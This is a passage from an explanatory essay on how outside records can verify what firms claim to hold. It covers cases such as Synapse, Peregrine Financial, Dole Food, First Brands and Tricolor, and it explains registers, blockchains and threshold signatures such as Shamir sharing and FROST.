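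Suppose a pooled account holds 50 million, but the ledger shows customer balances totaling 58 million. The bank can prove how much it holds but cannot prove that the ledger is wrong. If it pays each customer in full on request, the money will run out before everyone is paid. Stopping all payments is then the cautious choice, although it locks out customers whose balances nobody disputes.

Some customers' money was in demand deposit accounts instead of the pooled ones. In July 2024 the Synapse trustee (2024) knew of no reported shortfall in the demand deposit accounts and expected the banks to repay that money soon. This suggests that the trouble came from the pooled accounts, though the ledger covered both kinds.

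Synapse and the banks kept separate records of the same money, so reconciling them daily could have exposed the gap while it was small and people who understood the ledger were still employed. The banks had reason to insist on daily reconciliation. Customers had none of the information they would have needed to detect the gap, and many believed that federal deposit insurance protected them. But that insurance pays out when a bank fails, and no partner bank had failed.

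In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule to deal with this. A bank holding pooled accounts of this kind would have to keep records of each owner and balance, and reconcile them every business day. It could rely on another company's records only if it had direct and continuous access to them, even if that company went bankrupt. The rule would put the list of owners partly beyond the intermediary's control. It would also cost the banks money, and companies like Synapse appealed to banks largely because they did this work for them.

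### The British rules since May 2026

Britain has a similar problem with payment firms and issuers of electronic money, which hold customers' money without being banks. They must *safeguard* it by keeping it in separate accounts or by buying insurance or a guarantee. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises them, found that firms that failed between early 2018 and mid-2023 were short by 65% of their customers' funds on average, according to Vixio's *'We'll Be Watching'*.

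Under rules that took effect on 7 May 2026, firms must reconcile customers' money every business day, report to the FCA every month and have a qualified auditor examine their safeguarding every year. According to Linklaters' *FCA confirms tougher safeguarding rules for payments and e-money*, a firm is exempt from the audit if it has not had to safeguard more than £100,000 at any time in the previous 53 weeks. Herrington Carmichael's *FCA reforms to the safeguarding regime for payments and e‑money firms* explains that a firm that relies on insurance must make plans at least three months before the cover expires and be ready to switch to separate accounts if it cannot renew.

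Each firm must also keep a *resolution pack*, the documents and records an administrator would need to return customers' money. Regulation Tomorrow's *PS25/12* (2025) lists it among the main changes. A good pack would have saved Synapse's trustee much of her difficulty, provided its ledger was right.

R is still the weak point, because the firm does the daily reconciliation itself, using its own list of customers, and an auditor may not look at it for months. MF Global also calculated its position every day, and it sent regulators false figures on the two days when true ones would have alarmed them. Monthly reports to the FCA would be too slow to catch a collapse like that, but they might well catch a shortfall that grows over a year or two, which is probably how a gap of 65% usually arises.

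The FCA had wanted to go further and give customers a statutory trust like the one in the Lehman case. In 2022 the Court of Appeal ruled in the case of Ipagoo, a failed electronic money firm, that the existing payment rules do not create such a trust, although customers have a prior claim on money the firm should have safeguarded. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulatory Update* reports that the FCA shelved the plan after strong opposition and calls this a win for the industry. A trust would make it clearer who owns the money, but it would not replace money a firm had already spent. The FCA says it will see how firms respond to the new rules before deciding whether to tighten them again.

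## Getting the bank's record without passing through the firm

In July 2012 Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker, claimed to have more than $220 million of its customers' money in an account at U.S. Bank. The account held about $5 million. U.S. Bank was independent of Peregrine and had the correct balance in its records, but Peregrine's founder and sole owner, Russell Wasendorf, had spent about twenty years giving forged bank records to everyone who asked.

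The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, audited Peregrine under the CFTC's oversight. In its *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found these balances in the account:

| Date | Peregrine's records | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2010 | about $207 million | under $10 million |
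| 30 March 2011 | about $218 million | under $10 million |
| 9 July 2012 | about $225 million | about $5 million |

Wasendorf admitted in his plea agreement that the fraud ran from the early 1990s until July 2012, and a judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison. He took more than $215 million, according to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) against U.S. Bank. More than 24,000 customers lost most of their money.

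### A post office box in Cedar Falls

Wasendorf, Peregrine's owner, was the only person at the firm who saw the bank's original statements. When one arrived, he made a counterfeit within a few hours and gave it to the accounting department, according to a confession that Fox (2012) quotes. The accounting staff, who knew nothing of the fraud, then reconciled their ledger with the counterfeit. Separating their duties from Wasendorf's gave no protection, because he controlled the only bank record they could check against.

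Wasendorf also rented a post office box in Cedar Falls and listed it as the bank's address on the forged statements, as farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, explains. The NFA mailed its confirmation requests to the box, and Wasendorf filled them in and sent them back. The address did not look odd because banks often use post office boxes for confirmation requests, as Roth (2012), the NFA's president, told the Senate in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*.

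Peregrine's outside auditor, who worked alone, made the same mistake. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 6675-13* (2013), Peregrine's accounting staff gave her the request and an envelope, and she posted it to Wasendorf's box. She relied on the firm for the address, which an auditor has to get from a source the firm didn't supply.

Wasendorf also forged printouts of the bank's online balances. The CFTC missed the fraud too. After MF Global collapsed, it led a review of the 70 brokers that held customer money and announced in January 2012 that all of them were segregating that money properly. The reviewers used the brokers' own records and did not confirm balances elsewhere, according to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine's fraud went undetected in two U.S. agency reviews*.

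### The true figure in the NFA's files

In May 2011 one of the NFA's forms reached a real banker at U.S. Bank, although it was addressed to Wasendorf's box. She filled in the true balance, $7.1 million, and returned the form to the NFA. According to the CFTC, she also told Wasendorf about the form and gave him a copy. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent the NFA his own version. An earlier *PFGBest Update* by RCM Alternatives, a futures brokerage, quotes a press report that his version arrived a few days later as a fax that appeared to come from the bank.

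The NFA therefore had the bank's own figure, about 3% of what Peregrine claimed, 14 months before the collapse. The audit supervisor didn't compare it with Peregrine's documents. According to RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a junior auditor accepted the "corrected" version and assumed the supervisor would deal with the matter.

These details come from a review of the NFA's audits by Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm hired by the NFA's public directors. According to National Futures Association (2013), the reviewers interviewed 32 people, examined more than 190,000 documents, and found the audits competent overall. The NFA's announcement left out most of the reviewers' criticisms. Finberg (2013) quotes several in *NFA Ignores Independent Audit Criticism and Pats Themselves On The Back*, including that some auditors did not know that only Wasendorf saw the original statements.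 The auditors may well have followed every required step, since the steps allowed them to mail a letter to an address the firm had supplied.

There were other warning signs. Peregrine lost more than $12 million between 2000 and 2011, while Wasendorf put more than $69 million into it, and no auditor pressed him on where he got the money. But the reviewers found no customer complaints or whistleblowers. The rule FTI proposed after Madoff depends on a specific allegation, so it would never have applied, and only a routine check could have caught Wasendorf.

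### The switch to electronic confirmation

The NFA began its next examination in mid-June 2012 and told Peregrine that it would now confirm balances through a website. In electronic confirmation, an intermediary verifies who answers for each bank and passes the auditor's request to that person, so a firm can't divert the request to a post office box it has rented. The firm still has to authorize the bank to reply. Wasendorf did so on Sunday 8 July, a week after the NFA asked. He attempted suicide the next day and left a note admitting the fraud.

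The regulators told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and bring its manager onto a conference call, and the manager said the balance was about $5 million. A phone call in an earlier year might not have obtained the balance. The CFTC alleges that, at Wasendorf's request, U.S. Bank's computer system carried a note on the account reading "no account balance confirmations authorized", and staff had to refer all questions to one of two bankers.

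The NFA's auditors did stop the fraud in their final examination, as its chairman said, but the move away from paper confirmations seems to have started with Bank of America. According to RCM Alternatives, an NFA director told the reviewers that the bank had announced, some time after 2008, that it would no longer accept them. The bank's wish to handle less paper may have contributed more to Wasendorf's exposure than any suspicion of him.

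### The remedy: letters, access and a daily comparison

The new system starts with an *acknowledgment letter*. The broker writes to the bank in wording the CFTC prescribes, listing the accounts that contain customers' money. The bank signs the letter and files it with the CFTC through an online form for depositories. Wasendorf had forged such a letter, and the NFA had taken the address of his post office box from it. A broker may now use only banks that agree to let regulators examine the accounts at any reasonable time and to answer their questions promptly and directly. The owner can therefore no longer tell the bank not to confirm a balance.

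The second part was *read-only access*, which lets a regulator log in and see an account but not move money. Rules the CFTC adopted in 2013 required banks to give its staff this access to balances and transactions. vLex's *CFTC Issues Time-Limited No-Action Relief To Futures Commission Merchants* reports that the staff temporarily excused some depositories from the requirement in July 2014.

The third part is a comparison made every business day. By noon, each broker reports how much customer money it should have held at the previous day's close and how much it did hold, according to the National Futures Association's *NFA Regulatory Requirements* (2014). The banks separately report the balances. Software run for the NFA and CME Group, which operates futures exchanges, compares the broker's report with the banks' and sends an alert if they differ materially. Brokers may not keep customers'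 money at a bank that does not report daily, according to FindKnowDo's *NFA Notice to Members*.

Suppose a broker reports $225 million at one bank and the bank reports $223 million. A customer's $2 million transfer still in transit might explain the difference, and staff can check for it the next day. If the bank reports $5 million, no plausible delay explains the gap. Peregrine would have triggered an alert for a gap of this second kind on the system's first day. The comparison would probably also have exposed the $540 million that MF Global's staff added to a report by hand.

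When the system began in February 2013, the banks sent their figures to an outside company, AlphaMetrix360. By October its parent was in financial trouble and paying clients late, so the NFA dropped AlphaMetrix360. Finberg (2013), in *NFA Ousts AlphaMetrix 360 Due to Financial Woes, Monitoring System in Question*, reports that the system then covered more than 2,000 bank accounts. The NFA told brokers that it and CME had developed systems to collect the figures themselves. The episode does not appear to have corrupted any balances, but an intermediary that carries the bank's record to the verifier also needs checking.

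### Why the CFTC gave up its own access

The CFTC ended the read-only requirement effective 21 February 2025. Its *Fact Sheet and Q&A* (2024) cites practical difficulties, the risk of cyberattack and the fact that the same information can be obtained in other ways. CFTC staff now rely mainly on the daily comparison run by CME and the NFA. Banks must still allow examinations and answer the CFTC directly. Commissioner Kristin Johnson said the old requirement drained resources at both agencies and banks, according to Global Relay's *CFTC amends investor safeguard rules*.

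The change is reasonable if the purpose is to verify balances. A login that nobody uses every day adds little to an automatic comparison. Logins to brokers' segregated accounts, which held $511 billion of customers' money in August 2024, are also an attractive target for thieves.

A closing balance leaves out individual transactions, so it does not show where money went during the day. The CFTC alleges that between June 2008 and June 2012 Wasendorf used more than 30% of the money paid into the account for himself and his other companies. One transfer of about $2.5 million went to his wife as part of their divorce. Anyone reading the list of payments could have asked why customers' money was going to her, but regulators now have to request that list. They are most likely to do so after an alert, and a broker that steals money and lowers its reported figure by the same amount will not trigger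 one.

### What the daily comparison cannot catch

The comparison covers only disclosed accounts. Suppose a broker tells a new customer to send 1 million to an undisclosed account and leaves her off its customer list. The bank's and the broker's figures for the disclosed accounts will still agree. She has evidence of her payment but no reason to report it until she asks for her money back.

A regulator who sees an account's true balance can also miss a claim against it. In August 2011 Peregrine guaranteed a $6.4 million loan from U.S. Bank to Wasendorf's construction company. According to the CFTC, the guarantee gave the bank a claim on everything Peregrine kept there, including about $7.6 million in the customer account. The law forbids banks to treat customers' money this way, and the CFTC sued U.S. Bank.

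The system also assumes that the bank is real and honest. The auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, relied on false confirmations that others held money for it. An automatic feed from the bank's main ledger is harder to fake than a signed form, because a corrupt branch employee would have to alter the ledger. The more ordinary danger is a bank that keeps accurate records but does not want to upset a good customer. Peregrine's banker at U.S. Bank had seen a 2004 financial statement from the firm that listed about $90 million in the account, although the balance never exceeded $54 million. She had both figures and, as far as the CFTC's complaint shows, told no regulator. Customers sued the bank, which agreed to pay $44.5 million, according to Gibbs Law Group's *Peregrine Financial Group Lawsuit*.

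A firm can also borrow money to fill a gap on the day someone checks. If an auditor confirms the balance once a year on a date the firm knows, borrowing $220 million for that night at 5% annual interest costs only about $30,000. If the balance is checked daily, hiding the same gap costs $11 million a year, and the firm has to find a lender who will leave the money in place. Even then, a broker could use customers' money in the morning and return it before the close.

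Finally, someone has to respond to the alerts. If late payments caused a mismatch in 1% of 2,000 accounts each day, the staff would get about 20 false alarms a day. They would soon learn to expect an innocent explanation, like the one the NFA's auditors accepted in May 2011. An alert is more useful if the person who closes it has to get the explanation from the bank, and if a second person reviews any large gap.

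### Open banking for ordinary companies

Most companies have no regulator that can make their banks report every day. A possible substitute is *open banking*, a set of software interfaces through which a bank lets an outside provider read a customer's account with the customer's consent. European Union and British law require banks to give licensed providers this access to payment accounts. A company's owner would approve the connection on the bank's website, and the provider would collect the balance each day and pass it to the company's auditor or lender.

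The verifier should choose and pay the provider. If the company does, it could forge the provider's reports, as Wasendorf forged the bank's. The company can also withdraw its consent, so a loan agreement might treat a broken connection as seriously as a missed payment. The verifier still needs other ways to find accounts that the company does not connect, and to find loans, which these interfaces generally don't cover.

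For a firm with two accounts at one large bank, the cost is probably small. A group with 300 accounts in 40 countries would still need confirmation letters in the many places where the interfaces aren't available. The CFTC found direct access troublesome to run even with legal power over the banks it dealt with, so a private auditor should expect some difficulty.

Privacy is a better objection to getting records directly from the bank. A company's payments can show what each employee earns, which suppliers it depends on and, at a clinic, who the patients are. The owner authorizes access, but the employees, suppliers and patients have not consented. A provider serving thousands of companies would also hold all this data in one place, where a single breach could expose it.

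Sharing only the balance avoids most of this, and the balance alone would have exposed Peregrine. Under a sensible arrangement, the bank would send the verifier the balance every day, but send the payment records only when the figures disagree and for a few random days each year. The random days would keep a company with consistent balances from assuming that nobody will check where the money went.

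## Public registers and securities depositories

A bank's record settles how much money a firm has in an account, but not whether the firm owns its warehouse, how many shares it has issued or whether it has already pledged its inventory to another lender. A verifier can often check these in a *register*, an official list of rights or facts that an outside office keeps. How much an entry proves depends mainly on whether the entry itself legally creates the right.

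### Registers that create rights and registers that store claims

Under *Torrens title*, the land system that Robert Torrens introduced in South Australia in 1858, a buyer becomes the owner when the registrar enters her name. Such a register is *constitutive*, because the entry creates the right. Most US counties instead keep a *storing* register, in which the office files copies of deeds without vouching for them. If a man sells a field he never owned and the buyer files her deed, she still does not own the field.

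Registration on a constitutive register can make a buyer the owner of land even when an earlier entry rested on a forgery, as a New Zealand case shows. Mrs Frazer forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of their land. The lenders registered the mortgage, went unpaid and sold the land to a Mr Walker, who then registered his purchase. In 1967 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, held that Walker owned the land despite the forgery, because he and the lenders had acted honestly. Torrens systems usually compensate an owner who loses land this way.

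If a company's accounts value a warehouse at 3 million but a Torrens register lists somebody else as its owner, the company does not have legal title, and no entry in its own books can change that. But the registered owner may be holding the building in trust for another person, and the register does not show whether it is worth 3 million.

### Companies House

The British company registry, Companies House, creates some of the facts it records and only stores others. A company exists only once the registrar has incorporated it, so nobody can dispute whether it exists. The company itself supplies its address, its accounts and the names of its directors. For most of the registry's history, the registrar had to accept any properly completed form and could not ask whether it was true.

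In 2013 Kevin Brewer, whose business set up companies, registered one with Vince Cable as a director. Cable, the minister responsible for Companies House, didn't know he had been listed until Brewer wrote to tell him how easy it had been. Brewer later listed other politicians as directors in the same way. In 2018 a court convicted him of filing false information and ordered him to pay more than £12,000. The government called it the first case of its kind.

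A 2023 law gave the registrar at Companies House a duty to look after the accuracy of the register. Since March 2024 the registrar has been able to question filings, reject inconsistent ones and remove false information. A company's official address can no longer be a post office box like the one Wasendorf used in the Peregrine fraud. Companies House replaces improper addresses with a default address of its own, and can strike off companies that never supply a proper one.

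Since 18 November 2025, new directors have also had to prove their identity. So have people who control a company, mostly those with more than a quarter of its shares or votes. Existing directors had a year to comply. Companies House expected the rule to cover six to seven million people.

An identity check would have stopped Brewer, who could not have matched Cable's face or produced his passport. It does much less to stop a real person from lending her name for a fee, and nothing to stop a verified director from filing false accounts. There is still little evidence of how well the checks work. Counts of people verified and addresses removed measure the registrar's activity, not how many false entries remain. A fall in new companies would also be hard to interpret, because the fee for setting one up has risen sharply since 2024. Checking a random sample of entries against outside evidence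 every year would be a better test.

### How a depository counts shares

Shares in a large company change hands too often for the company to record every buyer, so most markets use a chain of records. The company, or *issuer*, records the central securities depository or its nominee as the holder. The depository records how many shares each *participant*, usually a bank or broker, has. Each participant records how many belong to each client.

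Suppose an issuer has 1,000 shares, all in the depository:

| Participant | Account at the depository | Clients' shares in the participant's books |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 500 | 500 |
| Broker B | 300 | 340 |
| Bank C | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,040 |

The depository has to keep this equation true:

N = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

where N is the number of shares in the depository and each P is one participant's account. Here 500 + 300 + 200 = 1,000. *Article 37 Integrity of the issue*, part of the EU's 2014 regulation on depositories, requires them to check this at least once a day. It also forbids overdrafts and the creation of securities in the settlement system.

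The detailed rules in *Chapter IX Reconciliation Measures* also require the depository to take each account's balance at the previous close, apply the day's settlements and compare the result with the new closing balance. Every credit to one account needs a matching debit to another. If a clerk credited Bank C with 40 shares and debited nobody, the accounts would add up to 1,040, and the daily check would find the extra 40. Participants must also give the depository whatever information it needs to resolve a mismatch. If the depository can't correct a wrongly created or deleted holding by the end of the next business day, it must suspend settlement in that security.

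None of this catches the error in the last column of the table, where Broker B has credited its clients with 40 more shares than it holds. The depository's accounts still add up to 1,000. The depository keeps one pooled account for B's clients and doesn't know their names. As with client money, only B's own books show what B owes. A verifier with one large client's statement might expose the shortfall, as comparing Madoff's depository account with Fairfield's papers did. But if each of B's clients has 10 shares, no single statement will look wrong.

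Some depositories, including those in the Nordic countries, keep accounts in investors' own names. The EU rule includes these accounts in the daily count, which closes the gap for those investors. However, pooled accounts are cheaper to run and let brokers settle many clients' trades at once.

### Dole Food: 49 million claims on 37 million shares

The US company Dole Food bought out its public shareholders on 1 November 2013 at $13.50 a share. Some of them sued, and a settlement in December 2015 provided for a further $2.74 a share plus interest. The class entitled to this payment held 36,793,758 shares, but the settlement administrator received apparently valid claims for 49,164,415, about a third more.

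*In re Dole Food Company, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Vice Chancellor Laster, 2017) describes how the administrator tried to find the error. The administrator reviewed every claim again and matched the largest ones against the Depository Trust Company's list of its participants' holdings, but this removed only 48,758 shares from the excess of more than 12 million. The administrator then wrote to 127 participants, and 18 replied.

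The ordinary delay in settling trades could produce double claims without any fraud. US trades took three business days to settle at the time, and more than 32 million Dole shares changed hands in the last three days before the buyout closed. The depository's ledger did not yet show all those trades, so a seller's broker could claim for shares still in its account while the buyer claimed for the same shares.

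The other was short selling, in which a trader borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later for less. Suppose Anna has 100 shares with a broker. The broker lends them to Carl, as its agreement with Anna allows, and Carl sells them to Boris. Anna's statement still shows 100 shares, and so does Boris's, while the depository records just 100 shares, now with Boris's broker. Clients' apparent holdings thus exceed the shares issued by the number that traders have sold short:

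L = N + S

where L is the total on clients' statements and S the number sold short. Traders had shorted about 2.9 million Dole shares by the day before the buyout, so at least 9.5 million of the excess must have come from unsettled trades, last-minute short sales or mistakes in the claims.

Finding the true owners would have required records from more than 800 banks and brokers, and perhaps from their clients. Laster called the attempt "an expensive and time-consuming exercise in futility". He rejected paying all the claims in proportion, because about a quarter of the money would have gone to people with no right to it. Instead he sent the money through the depository, which charged a base fee of $2,250 and had already paid out the original $13.50 a share. Each participant then had to work out which of its clients should be paid.

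The depository's ledger was sufficient to divide the money among banks and brokers, but not to decide between Anna and Boris. Their brokers' statements, which would normally count as good outside evidence, couldn't settle the question either, because both were valid on their face. US trades have settled in one business day since May 2024, so a similar buyout today would leave fewer trades unsettled, but share lending would still produce two apparent owners.

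### How a register stops an asset being pledged twice

A borrower can pledge the same asset to two lenders if neither checks for other claims. Suppose a finance company pledges a customer's car loan to Bank A, and Bank A enters the loan's number in a register. If the law gives priority to whoever registers first, Bank B has a strong reason to look up the number before lending, and it will find Bank A's claim. The register protects Bank B only if the loan has a number that the borrower cannot change, other lenders register their claims, and Bank B does the search itself.

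Lenders make the entries and lose if they leave them out. In Britain, a lender generally has 21 days to register a company's pledge at Companies House. Otherwise the pledge has no force against a liquidator or the company's other creditors. The register can therefore help a verifier find an undisclosed secured loan, because the lender has probably put its name there. Unsecured loans don't appear on it.

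The US system is less precise. A lender files a short notice with a state office under the borrower's name, often describing the collateral as all the borrower's assets. The next lender can see from the notice that somebody has a claim, but the notice need not list particular invoices or loans, and the office will accept a second notice covering the same ones. Lenders generally get the detailed lists from the borrower.

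### First Brands

First Brands, a US supplier of brakes, filters and other car parts, filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025 with $12 million in cash and over $9 billion in liabilities. Much of its financing came from *factoring*, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices to get part of the money early.

In January 2026 federal prosecutors charged First Brands' founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), staff allegedly sold factoring firms invoices that were fake, inflated or already pledged, and the company allegedly pledged some collateral two or three times. Companies that Patrick James owned also allegedly bought inventory from First Brands and borrowed against it as if it were free of other claims, though First Brands' main lenders already had a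 claim on it. State offices index notices of lenders' claims by borrower, so to find the earlier claim, the new lenders would have had to search for First Brands as well as James's companies.

The brothers pleaded not guilty, but two former executives have admitted fraud. Peter Brumbergs told a judge that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and double-pledged collateral, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). Stephen Graham, the former finance chief, pleaded guilty in March 2026 and is to testify against the brothers (Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers* (2026)). Cooperating witnesses have a reason to blame their superiors, but their admissions are strong evidence that double pledging took place.

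The bankruptcy court also appointed an examiner, Martin De Luca, who in April 2026 reported evidence of "widespread fraud" against the factors. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* describes how he thought the fraud worked. First Brands uploaded spreadsheets of invoices to a financing platform, and the North American factors typically neither saw the invoices nor checked them against the company's database. European banks often took the data directly from a client's accounting system, and European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down. This comparison comes from First Brands executives De Luca interviewed. It probably overstates the benefit of direct access, since a company can also enter fake invoices in its accounting system.

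A more serious weakness was that First Brands collected its customers' payments and passed them on to the factors. If customers had paid the factors directly, a fake invoice would have brought in nothing, and two factors who had bought the same invoice would have claimed the same payment. De Luca found that First Brands could repay one factor, Leucadia, with money from new factoring instead of from customers.

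9fin, a financial news service, reports that De Luca found "colorable" claims against James, meaning claims plausible enough to pursue. The examiner's report is not a judgment, and James denies fraud. He says the report identifies no document showing that he did anything wrong, and that it counts about $720 million in transfers to entities connected with him while leaving out roughly $600 million that went back to accounts First Brands could use.

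In August 2026, Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the company's plan for paying its creditors, and on 1 September he moved the case to liquidation. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *First Brands After Conversion* (2026) notes that his ruling on the plan did not decide the criminal charges or the civil claims. De Luca did not get the additional money he had requested to continue his work, so the disputes over who owned which invoices remained open.

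### Tricolor

Tricolor sold cars to people with poor credit and lent them the money to buy. It used those loans as collateral to borrow from banks and bond investors. It went into liquidation on 10 September 2025. According to the indictment announced by the U.S. Department of Justice that December, Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. If so, its pledges exceeded its assets by about $800 million, the kind of excess that a depository's daily count is meant to rule out for shares.

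In August 2026 the SEC filed its own complaint, *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold*, against three former Tricolor executives. It alleges that the company raised more than $1.9 billion from bond investors while pledging the same loans to several bond deals and lenders. A summary published with Pape's *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud* (2026) describes one lender's analysis from August 2025, which found about $365.5 million of loans pledged twice across seven bond deals. A lender could evidently find the duplicates by comparing the lists, but this happened only weeks before the company failed.

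Three former executives have pleaded guilty and are cooperating with prosecutors, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026). Chu, the former chief executive, is due to stand trial on 25 January 2027. In November 2026 a judge excluded some of the evidence agents had seized from his devices and accounts but allowed the rest (Cameron, *Ex-Tricolor CEO Gets Partial Win Over Device Searches*, 2026). No court had by then decided whether Chu directed the double pledging, though his colleagues' guilty pleas leave little doubt that Tricolor deceived its lenders.

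A register of individual pledges would probably have helped more at Tricolor than at First Brands. Every modern US car has a unique vehicle identification number, so lenders could have registered the numbers of the cars pledged to them and found the duplicates at once. A borrower that invented a number to avoid a match would risk naming a car that did not exist or that belonged to a stranger. Sellers choose their own invoice numbers, however, so First Brands could have sold the same invoice to one factor as number 1001 and to another as number 2001, and the register would not have shown a duplicate.

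A register of pledges cannot show that an invoice is genuine. A factor has to confirm that with the customer. Nelson Mullins recommends such confirmations, along with outside counts of stock and unique identifiers shared across lenders. Lenders may not want competitors to see whom they finance, but a register could keep entries private and report only conflicts between them.

### Blockchains as registers

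A blockchain can do part of a depository's work without a central office. Many computers keep copies of the record, and each checks that a transfer takes from one address what it adds to another, so a holder cannot give himself more coins by editing his own copy. For a coin that exists only on the blockchain, the record is close to constitutive of ownership, because whoever can sign for an address can spend what it contains. A court may still find that this person stole the coins and order him to return them.

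Anyone can look up an address on a public register and see its balance and the date of every transfer in or out. If a company borrows 500 coins just before an audit and returns them just after, both transfers remain visible.

A Bitcoin address does not show who controls it. In a Florida lawsuit, lawyers for Craig Wright, an Australian who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, listed thousands of addresses said to be his. In May 2020 somebody used the keys to 145 of them to sign a message calling Wright a liar and a fraud. The coins had been visible to everyone since 2009, but before the message nobody could tell from the blockchain that someone other than Wright had the keys.

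A verifier can ask a company to sign a message with the key to its address, which proves that someone with the key cooperated at that moment. That person may be a friend doing the company a favor, and somebody else may have a copy of the key. Some addresses need signatures from several key holders, and this is not always visible on the blockchain. A signature also does not show whether the company owes the coins to its customers or has pledged them to a lender under an ordinary contract.

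When a token stands for something outside the blockchain, the record is usually a storing register again. A warehouse owner can issue 100 tokens, each representing one bar of gold, when the warehouse contains only 60 bars. The blockchain prevents anyone from spending a token twice, but it does not prevent the owner from promising gold he does not have.

In a footnote to the Dole decision, Laster suggested that distributed ledgers might solve the problem behind the case by keeping "a single and comprehensive stock ownership ledger". That would work if investors held shares at their own addresses, trades settled at once and the ledger recorded every share loan as a transfer from lender to borrower. Many investors would probably still want a broker to hold their keys. If the broker kept all its clients' shares at one address, the ledger would show only a single total for the broker, as the Depository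 Trust Company's ledger did in 2013.

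## Splitting control of an asset among several key holders

A blockchain's computers authorize a transfer by checking only its *digital signature*, a number that only someone with the address's private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. No bank has to approve the payment, so whoever holds the private key controls the asset. A copy of the key works as well as the original, so a thief who photographs it can spend the coins, and the owner may not notice until they are gone.

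Opening a chest at the Exchequer took two knights with different keys. Cryptocurrency owners can split control similarly in two ways. In a *multi-signature wallet*, each holder has a complete private key, and a program on the blockchain releases the coins only when enough holders have signed, for example any three of five. In a *threshold signature* scheme, there is one public key, each holder has a share of the matching private key, and nobody needs to have the whole key.

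In *Custody Rule Modernization*, Brennan and Stolkin (2025) accept either multi-signature wallets or threshold signatures for safeguarding clients' crypto assets, but the two methods give a verifier different evidence. With a multi-signature wallet, a verifier can usually see on the blockchain how many keys there are and which ones signed a payment, but not whether one person holds several of them. A threshold signature looks like an ordinary signature, so it works wherever ordinary ones do and keeps the holders private, but a verifier cannot tell from the blockchain whether anyone has split the key.

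### Sharing a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Ordinary padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, so Shamir uses algebra instead.

Two points determine a straight line, while a single point lies on many. To let any two of three people recover the secret 7, a *dealer* draws a random line that has the value 7 at x = 0:

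f(x) = 7 + 3x

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer gives f(1) = 10 to Dina, f(2) = 13 to Emil and f(3) = 16 to Faye.

Dina and Faye can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a *Lagrange weight*, which depends only on whose shares they are combining:

- Dina's weight is 3 ÷ (3 − 1) = 3 ÷ 2 = 10, because 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves 3.
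- Faye's weight is 1 ÷ (1 − 3) = 1 ÷ (−2) = 8, because −2 × 8 = −16, which is 1 modulo 17.

Then 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 100 + 128 = 228, and 228 = 13 × 17 + 7, so the secret is the remainder, 7.

On her own, Dina knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and if it were 16, the slope would be 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely however much computing power she has. For a higher threshold t, the dealer uses a curve that t points determine. Real schemes replace 17 with a prime number of about 76 digits.

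The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. A new line, 7 + 5x, gives the three holders 12, 0 and 5. A thief who stole Dina's old share last year and Faye's new one today would get 10 × 10 + 8 × 5 = 140, which leaves 4 instead of 7. However, two old shares still give 7, so at least two of the three holders must delete theirs.

Shamir's example is a company whose cheques need approval from three executives. Each inserts a card holding a share of the signing key into a machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. An executive who wants to forge a cheque needs two accomplices. But the machine briefly holds the complete key, so someone who has tampered with the machine could copy it.

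### Signing without rebuilding the key

Newer schemes avoid that moment. One of them is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify as RFC 9591, a document in the series that describes how the internet works. It produces *Schnorr signatures*. A single signer with the whole key s makes one by choosing a fresh random number r and publishing a disguised form of it, from which nobody can practically work out r. A public formula turns the disguised number, the public key and the message into a number c, the *challenge*. The signer then computes

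z = r + c × s

The formula only adds and multiplies, and s is a weighted sum of the shares, so each holder can compute part of z separately:

zᵢ = rᵢ + c × wᵢ × sᵢ

where sᵢ is the holder's share, wᵢ the Lagrange weight and rᵢ the holder's own random number. Let the challenge be 2, Dina's random number 5 and Faye's 4. Dina computes 5 + 2 × 10 × 10 = 205, which leaves 1. Faye computes 4 + 2 × 8 × 16 = 260, which leaves 5. Their parts add up to 6. A single signer with the whole key and the random number 5 + 4 = 9 would get 9 + 2 × 7 = 23, which also leaves 6. Dina and Faye have produced the same signature without either of them showing her share to anyone, because the random number hides it.

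FROST produces a signature in two rounds. In the first, each signer creates two random numbers and publishes their disguised forms. In the second, a coordinator sends out the message and the list of disguised numbers. Each signer blends her two random numbers in a proportion that depends on the message and the whole list, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes. She then sends back her part of the signature, and the coordinator adds the parts together. The coordinator never learns a secret and, even if dishonest, cannot forge a signature. Signers must never use a random number twice, because an attacker could subtract one of the resulting parts from the other and work out the signer's share of the key.

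One signer can stop a signing run by refusing to take part or by sending a wrong number. The coordinator can find out who sent a wrong number and start again with other holders, if there are enough of them.

### Getting rid of the dealer

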